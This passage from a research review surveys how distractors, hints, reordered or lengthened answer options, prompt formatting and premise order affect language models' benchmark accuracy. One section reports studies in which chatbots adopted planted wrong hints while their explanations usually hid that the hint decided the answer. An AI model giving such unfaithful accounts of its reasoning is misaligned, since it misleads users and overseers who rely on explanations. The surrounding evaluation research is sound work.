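Most of GPT-4o's drop in 2024 probably came from details that a reasonable reader might have used. The replication is much weaker evidence that models can ignore details that look important but aren't, because the filter may have removed such details.

### Adding more distractors, and training against them

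Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark, GSM-DC, that avoids most arguments about what counts as relevant. It generates each problem from a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. A program picks a path through the graph to the answer, then adds quantities that are not on the path.

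In one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. The official answer is 1, because GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5. The number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus is a distractor, because the answer doesn't depend on it. The graph lets the researchers choose the number of steps and distractors, and a program can check every line of a solution against it.

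One study gave six models problems with two to five steps and up to 15 distractors, along with five solved examples. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% of the time with fifteen. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors reduced accuracy less on problems with fewer steps.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a rough power law, in which the error rate grows in proportion to m^δ for m distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate δ at 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. With δ = 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or 3.8. Grok-3-Beta's error rate grew only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, so the general trend is more believable than the formula.

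The scores also understate how often the models reached the right answer, because a solution fails if it contains a single wrong equation or uses a quantity before defining it. Accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high. GPT-4.1 scored 26% with only one distractor, which suggests that the required format and the unusual arithmetic caused many failures by themselves.

To see whether training helps, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They repeated this with different numbers of distractors in the training problems. The figures below are the percentages of test problems in which the model got every step right.

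| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Heavy | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training with heavy distraction more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with light distraction lowered accuracy on clean problems and on longer ones. Yang and colleagues then added a search during answering, in which a second model scores partial solutions and the search continues only from the best. For the model trained with heavy distraction, this raised accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2% but made little difference on the shorter ones.

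These gains count against the Apple team's pessimism about fine-tuning, but they don't show that the trained model would do better on the kiwi problem. The same program generated the training and test problems, so the model may have learned to handle that program's sentences and little else.

### Unrelated text

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, compared several kinds of addition on the same benchmark, GSM8K. When they filled up to 90% of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) with unrelated Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, GPT-4o lost 62.5 points and Llama 3.1 405B lost 51.7, while o1-preview lost only 3.6. But when they added a few harmless details to the problem's story, such as that an omelette eater is a fitness enthusiast, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B lost nothing.

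Unrelated text did more harm than related details here, which looks like the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found. But the unrelated text was also far longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length. The prompt also falsely introduced the documents as context "you may find useful". The related details, which the tested models wrote themselves, sometimes came with advice on how to solve the problem. Each test drew its own random sample of only 56 questions, so o1-preview's loss amounts to two questions.

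Chatziveroglou and colleagues also added odd instructions, such as putting a colour name before every adjective. These lowered Mixtral 8x22B's score by 21.4 points but did not lower GPT-4o's.

A short unrelated sentence has a much smaller effect. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added three different sentences to 225 maths problems. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows each model's error rate as a multiple of its error rate on the unchanged problems.

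| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question about whether the answer could be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

In the paper's results, the cat fact had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

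The main finding is that the sentences tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, or about ten problems out of 225. But a problem counts as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If the 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts at the unchanged problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, close to the measured 8.0%. A model's errors tend to recur on the same problems, so the true chance rate is lower. Even so, a good part of the tripling may come from the extra attempts. As with Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, the effect could be small on average but larger on particular questions.

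The added sentences also seemed to make answers longer. R1's answer more than doubled in length in 16% of cases, compared with 10% for o1 and 6% for o3-mini. Rajeev and colleagues don't compare these increases with how much the length varies when a model answers the unchanged question again, so the added sentences may not have caused all of them.

### Hints that point to a wrong answer

Of the three sentences, the question about 175 hurt R1 most, and it is the only one that suggests an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the problem asks for the length of a triangle's side, which is 61. R1 found this in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, it wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, and then settled on 175 on the grounds that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175".

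Other researchers use much stronger hints, usually to study whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical design for multiple-choice questions. The tester picks one wrong option at random and uses it in six hints. One hint attributes that option to a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject. Others present it as the model's own earlier answer, as the letter an automated grader expects, or as taken from the answer key without permission.

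*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports how three commercial chatbots responded to hints in medical questions.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option when it was wrong | 80% | 74% | 85% |
| Drop in accuracy with a wrong hint, in points | 69 | 65 | 74 |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |

These drops are about as large as the worst in GSM-NoOp, or larger, but a hint is relevant evidence, unlike the sentences added in GSM-NoOp. A doctor who hears that a colleague favours another diagnosis may be right to reconsider. The models followed correct hints even more often than wrong ones, which suggests that their own knowledge still had some influence. However, they gave up correct answers easily, which is harder to defend.

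In their explanations, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time. A user reading the explanation would often not know that the hint had determined the answer.

### Reasoning models in 2026

In GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost less accuracy than any other strong model, but the largest recent test found that irrelevant text still harms newer reasoning models. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to a copy of each. Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7 Max, answered every version five times, both with and without a request for an explanation. The passage lowered accuracy for 37 of the 38 models. The average drop across all models was 12.3 points, and the largest was 27.3.

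| Type of model | Number of models | Without the passage | With the passage | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu's conclusion that reasoning ability gives no protection goes further than the data allow. The differences between the three drops are not statistically significant, but models that reason by default lost 17% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while models with no reasoning mode lost 31%. The groups also contain different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues isolated it in their gibberish experiments by changing the reasoning setting of the same model, and found that reasoning removed much of the instability.

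Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the harm from the passage. Wrong answers still usually came with a full explanation that led to them, so a reader couldn't spot the error from the form of the response. The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of that gap arises because accuracy can't fall on problems that a model already gets wrong without the passage.

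The main doubt about these results, which the GSM-NoOp replication also raised, is whether the added passages are all irrelevant. Akimitsu designed them to look relevant, and keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data. Other researchers can request the problems, but most readers can't check the passages themselves. If even a quarter of the passages gave an expert reason to change the calculation, they could account for much of the drop.

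Two tests in Bangla also found large losses. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% when school problems contained two distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), models specialised in reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without such training, lost far more, falling from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. But the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens per problem as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities that belonged to a different person or thing in the story, like the neighbour's shampoo in GSM-IC.

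*Lost in the Noise* (2026) studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it solved arithmetic problems containing misleading details, or distractors. The researchers measured attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gave far more attention to the distractor when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This is consistent with the distractor causing the errors, though a model that had already misread a problem would presumably also attend to the distractor.

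## Reordering and relabelling answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes their positions and letters but not their text. In the last row of the pencil table, for example, the correct answer, 7 pencils, moves from A to C. Many models choose a different option after such a change, partly because they tend to pick certain positions or labels regardless of content. Researchers call this tendency selection bias.

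A few questions can't be shuffled as written, because options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" change meaning when the other options move. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, rewrote such options by hand in three MMLU subjects before shuffling them.

### How a multiple-choice answer is scored

Testers score answers in two main ways. In the first, they end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable label counts as the answer. In the second, the model writes a reply and the tester extracts the letter from it. This works without access to the probabilities and lets the model write a chain of thought before answering.

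*One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an example of how the first method can go wrong. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model chose A, heat. They then rotated the options so that electrical, solar and light each appeared at A in turn, and the model chose A every time. In those three versions, heat received between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

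Phi-3-mini may have been biased toward the first option or toward the token "A". The first option is always labelled "A" in the usual layout, but a tester can separate the two effects by swapping the labels while the options stay in place, or by moving each option along with its label.

### The best and worst order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the most that reordering the answer options could change a model's accuracy. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answer to each question to look for one order that would make the model answer correctly and another that would make it answer incorrectly.

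| Questions | GPT-4: original order | GPT-4: worst to best | InstructGPT: original order | InstructGPT: worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 84.3% | 71.7% to 94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3% to 91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% to 97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6% to 98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% to 80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% to 72.0% |
| School chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3% to 90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3% to 82.8% |
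| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4% to 78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7% to 74.3% |

These ranges are much wider than the effect of an ordinary shuffle because the researchers chose the order separately for each question, using the worst order for the lower figures and the best for the upper ones. Guessing would also produce a wide range. On a question with three options, a model that guessed afresh each time would be right in at least one of the six orders 91% of the time, but would almost never be right in all six.

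Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the changes occur when the model is unsure which of its two or three leading options is right and their positions determine which one it picks. For example, on a question about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, both models were unsure whether the answer was "overpriced" or "expensive".

Their evidence for the uncertainty is indirect, because they had no access to either model's probabilities. Order affected the answers more on question sets where the models made more errors. They also asked the models whether more than one option was a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions where order had changed the answer. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the other questions, which they don't give.

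To isolate the effect of position, they removed all but the two leading options, and accuracy hardly rose. They take this as evidence of positional bias, but we'd also expect it if the models didn't know which of the two was right. Their experiments on placement are more convincing. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its favourite over the runner-up when the favourite was at A and the runner-up at E. InstructGPT was most likely to do so when these positions were reversed. Placing the two leading options side by side usually weakened the effect.

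Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Consider, Then Choose*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Order can't affect these answers, so they show how sure the model is of each option before it sees a list. They then gave the model the full list of 20 options in two different orders.

| Probability of the leading option, judged alone | Answers that changed when the options were shuffled |
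|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or more | 7% |

In over 90% of the cases where shuffling changed the model's answer, at least one of the two answers was among its three leading options. This fits the 2023 account well. It also explains why the number of options matters, since a longer list more often contains another plausible answer. On one set of banking questions, shuffling changed 4.7% of answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. The model's confidence in its answer from the full list averaged at least 93% even on the questions where order mattered most, so high confidence did not mean the answer was stable.

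### Separating position from label

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the effects of order and label. The researchers asked each question twice, the second time reversing the labels, the order of the options, or both. The table shows what each reversal does to the pencil options (A: 7, B: 12, C: 17, D: 2) and how many MMLU answers it changed.

| Reversed | Options in the second version | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
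|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | D: 7, C: 12, B: 17, A: 2 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% |
| Order only | D: 2, C: 17, B: 12, A: 7 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| Both | A: 2, B: 17, C: 12, D: 7 | 32.1% | 36.3% | 28.8% |

In tests of three models on six benchmarks, reordering the options changed more answers than relabelling them in 17 of 18 comparisons. Three other models, all from the Llama 2 family, showed no consistent pattern. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, reversing both the order and the labels changed fewer answers than reversing the order alone, so the two effects can partly cancel out.

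Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, had tested 20 models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models favour some options mainly because they prefer certain label tokens, and that position has a smaller, irregular effect. They measured accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of those four accuracies, which would be close to zero for a model with no preference. GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 on MMLU. Assigning the labels in a random order barely changed this (5.1), but removing them reduced it to 1.0.

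However, removing the labels also forced GPT-3.5 to answer by writing out the whole option. When Alzahrani and colleagues kept the labels in the prompt but scored the probability of each option's text, selection bias also fell. The bias may therefore arise mostly when a model has to produce a label. Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the random-label test on other models, but the results varied too much to rule out position as a cause.

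The two studies also measured different things. Wei's team counted individual answers that changed, while Zheng's team measured whether a model did better overall when the correct answer had a particular label. A model can change many answers without favouring any label on average. Even so, the claim that labels matter most doesn't hold for every model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which gave three models the answer options of legal questions without the questions themselves, found that the bias depended mainly on position and secondarily on the label.

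Models also differ in which options they tend to choose. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, Llama 30B's MMLU score rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 scored highest with the correct answer at C (74.2%) and lowest with it at D (60.9%). *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. Testers therefore can't correct for selection bias without measuring it in each model.

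### Dividing out the label's advantage

Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which treats the two kinds of bias together. It assumes that a model's probability for a label is a product of two things:

probability of a label ∝ prior for the label × belief in the option's content

The prior is how much the model favours a label before taking the option's text into account. Since B is normally also the second option, its prior includes any preference for that position. The symbol ∝ means the products have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

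Suppose a model's priors for the labels A to D are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Its belief is 0.40 for the right option and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the wrong ones. In the table, the right option is at D.

| Label | Prior | Belief in the option | Product | Observed probability | Observed ÷ prior | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
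| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

The model picks A, although its belief is higher for the option at D. If the correct option moves to A, its product rises to 0.16 and no other option's product can exceed 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the model answers correctly. Dividing the observed probabilities by the priors, as in the last two columns, recovers the beliefs exactly and gives the right answer in either order.

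If the model's belief in the right option is 0.90, order no longer matters. Even with the right option at D, the product of belief and prior is 0.135, while a rival at A with all the remaining belief reaches only 0.04. The largest prior here is 2.7 times the smallest, so order can change the choice only when the model's belief in the right option is less than 2.7 times its belief in the closest rival. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka described the same pattern, in which position matters only when a model is unsure.

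The tester sees only the observed probabilities, so the prior has to be estimated. PriDe does this by rotating the options of a question so that each one appears once under each label. For each label, it then averages the logarithms of the observed probabilities over the rotations. The model's beliefs about the options therefore add the same amount to every average, and any difference between the averages comes from the priors. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. PriDe estimates priors this way on a small sample of questions and applies their average to the remaining questions.

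The alternative is to average the model's answers over different orders of each question's options. The table shows how many times a tester has to run the model to cover 1,000 questions if PriDe uses 5% of them as its sample.

| Method | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| One run per question, no correction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PriDe | 1,150 | 1,200 |
| Average over rotations | 4,000 | 5,000 |
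| Average over every order | 24,000 | 120,000 |

Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe reduced selection bias about as well as averaging or better, especially when compute was limited, and usually raised accuracy too. Priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and asking it to consider them fairly didn't reduce its bias.

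Other forms of averaging take less computation. Wei and colleagues ran each question with its options in the original order and in reverse, then multiplied the two probabilities for each option, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU by more than two points. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took a majority vote over ten random orders, and InstructGPT gained up to 8 points while GPT-4 gained at most 2.

### What averaging leaves behind

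Huang, Teng and colleagues found that the starting order still affects a model's answers after averaging the logarithms over all the rotations. If PriDe's formula were exact, this averaging would cancel the priors and the order wouldn't matter. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, shuffling changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers without averaging and 24.7% with it. The model's belief in an option must therefore depend partly on how the other options are arranged, contrary to PriDe's assumption.

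Huang, Teng and colleagues designed a method called Runoff to avoid this problem. It scores each option separately and keeps the top few, usually about three. It then ranks these by score and compares them in every rotation of that ranking. Neither step uses the original order, so the result can't depend on it as long as the model gives the same output for the same prompt. With 20 options and three finalists, the model processes 20 + 3 × 3 = 29 options, whereas averaging over rotations requires 20 × 20 = 400. In practice, Runoff ran about three to four times faster than averaging. It was slightly less accurate on average, at 65.8% against 66.8% for Qwen3-8B. The largest losses were on reasoning questions, where scoring options separately more often eliminated the right one.

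A consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. Runoff removes the effect of option order on Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU-Pro, but the model still gets almost half of the questions wrong.

### Longer options

An option's length can also reveal whether it is correct. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the right option or one wrong option in each question without adding a hint. In a question about the capital of France, for example, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", or "Berlin" gains a clause about its vibrant culture and historical landmarks.

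| Model | MMLU, original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.7% | 90.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5% | 87.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The two versions differ by 53 points for the smallest Qwen model, so its score depends more on which option is longest than on what the model knows. They differ by 6 points for GPT-4o. The effect increased with the number of words. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% when the right option had up to ten words and 84.0% when it had at least twenty.

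Part of the gain from lengthening the right option could come from unintended hints, because the prompt gave GPT-4o the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one, but a subtle hint would be easy to miss. The fall in accuracy when a wrong option was lengthened is better evidence that models prefer longer options. Length may also be a useful clue in real exams, where a correct option sometimes needs extra words to be precise. A model that learned this from exam questions would have learned a real pattern, but not one that helps it understand the subject. The study didn't include any reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether they also prefer longer options.

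### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a larger change by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions with a chain of thought.

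The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. R1's loss amounts to six questions, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 19 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which lost the most. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. Whether the reasoning stays the same depends on the question. In the pencil question, it barely changes. If "none of the other answers" replaces 7, a solver still calculates 3 × 4 − 5, sees that 7 isn't listed and picks the new option.

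However, many medical questions ask for the best choice among several. In Bedi and colleagues' example, the original answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who sees that option only has to recognise it as better than the others. Without it, she has to think of reassurance herself or be confident that every listed option is wrong. Otherwise, she may reasonably choose the best remaining option. The clinician who checked the 100 questions found that the new option wasn't the right answer in 32 of them, which shows how easily this edit changes the problem.

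For questions of this kind, the replacement changes more than the surface of the question. It is a useful test because patients don't arrive with a list of options, but a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model was matching patterns. People might do worse too, and the study had no human participants. Models may also choose "None of the other answers" less often because it is seldom correct in the exams in their training data. Replacing a wrong option with the phrase would help to test this, but Bedi and colleagues don't report doing so.

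### Reasoning models and models that answer at once

Recent reasoning models are much less sensitive to the order of options. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, first with the five options in their original order and then with the options shuffled.

| Model | Right only in the original order | Right only when shuffled | Flip rate |
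|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

Ku concludes that the two small models, which were trained to imitate R1's chains of thought, answer partly at random and have no position bias, because as many questions flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This doesn't rule out a position bias, because if a model prefers A, a random shuffle moves some correct answers to A and others away from it, causing flips in both directions. Two other results support Ku's conclusion better. The models chose the five letters about equally often, and when the 7B model was given each question five times without changes, it gave the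 same answer every time on only 35% of them.

The strongest models in this test answer nearly every question correctly, so few of their answers can change when the options are reordered. However, the earlier comparison with repeated prompts also suggests that reordering has little effect, since it changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers no more often than repeating the same question did.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMLU with every correct answer placed at A, then at B, C and D. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scores, in percentage points, with reasoning mode switched off so that the models answered without a long chain of thought.

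| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five examples | With brief written steps | With steps, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Writing out steps usually reduced the difference, and did so more reliably than using a larger model. Few-shot examples sometimes made the difference much larger, possibly because their correct answers weren't spread evenly over the letters. The same problem may have affected the "Bob" experiment. GPT-5.2 was an exception, since its difference was largest when it both wrote out steps and was given examples.

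English results don't carry over to other languages. With written steps, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. These tests used fewer questions, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but a difference of 20 points could not.

When Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost equally well for every answer position. They describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only two, and the other, DeepSeek-V4, had little bias to begin with.

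Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't always help older models. It barely reduced GPT-3.5's selection bias in Zheng and colleagues' test. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked for an explanation before the answer, InstructGPT's accuracy fell on all five sets of questions, while GPT-4's rose on four and fell on one. If an option's position affects the answer only when a model is unsure, reasoning will help only if it is good enough to resolve that uncertainty.

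Some current models are designed to skip this step and return a probability for each option without writing anything. Developers use them for fast decisions, such as which tool a program should call next. Huang, Teng and colleagues shuffled the MMLU-Pro options for three of these models. This changed 7.7% of answers for Jev (the model that had trouble with new Linda problems), 22.3% for Mercury Decide and 27.7% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna gave identical answers to repeated prompts in this set-up, so random variation can't explain its changes. When a program uses such a model to choose a tool, the order of the options may depend only on how someone arranged the list of tools, and anyone who can rearrange the list can influence the choice.

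### Effects on leaderboard rankings

Leaderboards rank models by benchmark score, so a bias toward certain answer positions could change the ranking if it differs between models. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 11 open models. When they placed every correct MMLU answer at A, Llama 2 7B rose from 41.8% to 66.4% and from last place to first. This shows a strong bias, but it doesn't measure the error in published rankings, because no real benchmark puts every correct answer at A.

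Their test with shuffled options is more realistic. In the three subjects they had corrected by hand, Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose from ninth to fifth. But these subjects contain only a few hundred questions, and six of the models scored between 35% and 41% on the originals, so small random changes could reorder many of them.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models on MMLU with the answer options shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if a model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the results over two shuffles. Every model scored lower than on the original test. The chat version of Llama 3 70B fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and the chat version of Gemma 7B fell from 51.7% to 38.0%. Some drop was expected because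 this measure can never exceed the original score. The only change in ranking was that two versions of Mixtral, 0.2 points apart on the original test, swapped places.

The scoring method can matter as much as the order of the options. Besides scoring labels, Alzahrani and colleagues tried showing the model one option at a time and comparing the probabilities of the options' text. This almost eliminated selection bias but lowered accuracy and changed the models' ranking. They recommend a compromise in which the tester shows the model all the options and scores their text, although this also left some bias.

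A simpler precaution is to spread the correct answers evenly over the positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for questions from teaching exams. Some models avoided option D, but their scores from a single run were very close to their averages over four runs that put the correct answer in each position in turn.

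## Rewording, reformatting and rearranging the question

Besides the answer options, the writer of a prompt chooses its punctuation, its wording and the order of the facts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much punctuation and layout matter. They wrote rules that generate formats a person might use, differing only in details such as capital letters, colons, line breaks and list numbering. They tried these formats on 53 tasks with Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, always with solved examples in the prompt.

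In one task, the model reads a short passage and identifies whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt marked its two parts with "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among the four categories would score about 25%, so the colons apparently made the model favour categories that were nearly always wrong, much as a label preference does in a multiple-choice question.

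Most differences were far smaller. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest gap was 56. Part of a typical gap is due to chance. If the format only changed which of 1,000 questions a model happened to get right, the best and worst of ten formats could still differ by up to about five points, but chance can't explain a gap of 56.

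The effects were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small edits to a format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies were random numbers. The best format for one model often wasn't the best for another. When one of Llama 2 13B and 70B led the other by at least two points in one format, changing the format gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time.

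### The order of the premises

If A implies B, B implies C and A is true, then C is true, whatever order the three statements come in. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether the order affects language models' answers. One of their problems has nine facts, such as "Alice is duve", and 22 rules, such as "If fum, then wozz". The model must use at least ten of the rules to show that Alice is wozz. With the rules in the order in which the proof uses them, the model reached the right conclusion. With the rules shuffled, GPT-4 Turbo answered that it had found no clear path to "fum" and couldn't conclude that Alice is wozz.

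The table shows how often each model wrote a completely valid proof when the proof needed 12 rules and the problem contained no others.

| Model | Rules in order of use | Rules shuffled | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Inventing a fact was usually the most common error. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, so when they hadn't yet proved the next rule's condition, they sometimes asserted it anyway.

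Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This probably overstates the effect of an ordinary reordering, because they searched for orders that made a model fail. Some of the new orders are also harder for people. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, gets home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The reordered version mentions only at the end that he "lost 10 bills while getting home". The intended solution removes ten $20 bills at the start and ends with 240 $5 bills. The printed wrong answer removes ten $5 bills at the end, which leaves 290. Stories normally tell events in the order they happened, so this edit removes a useful clue.

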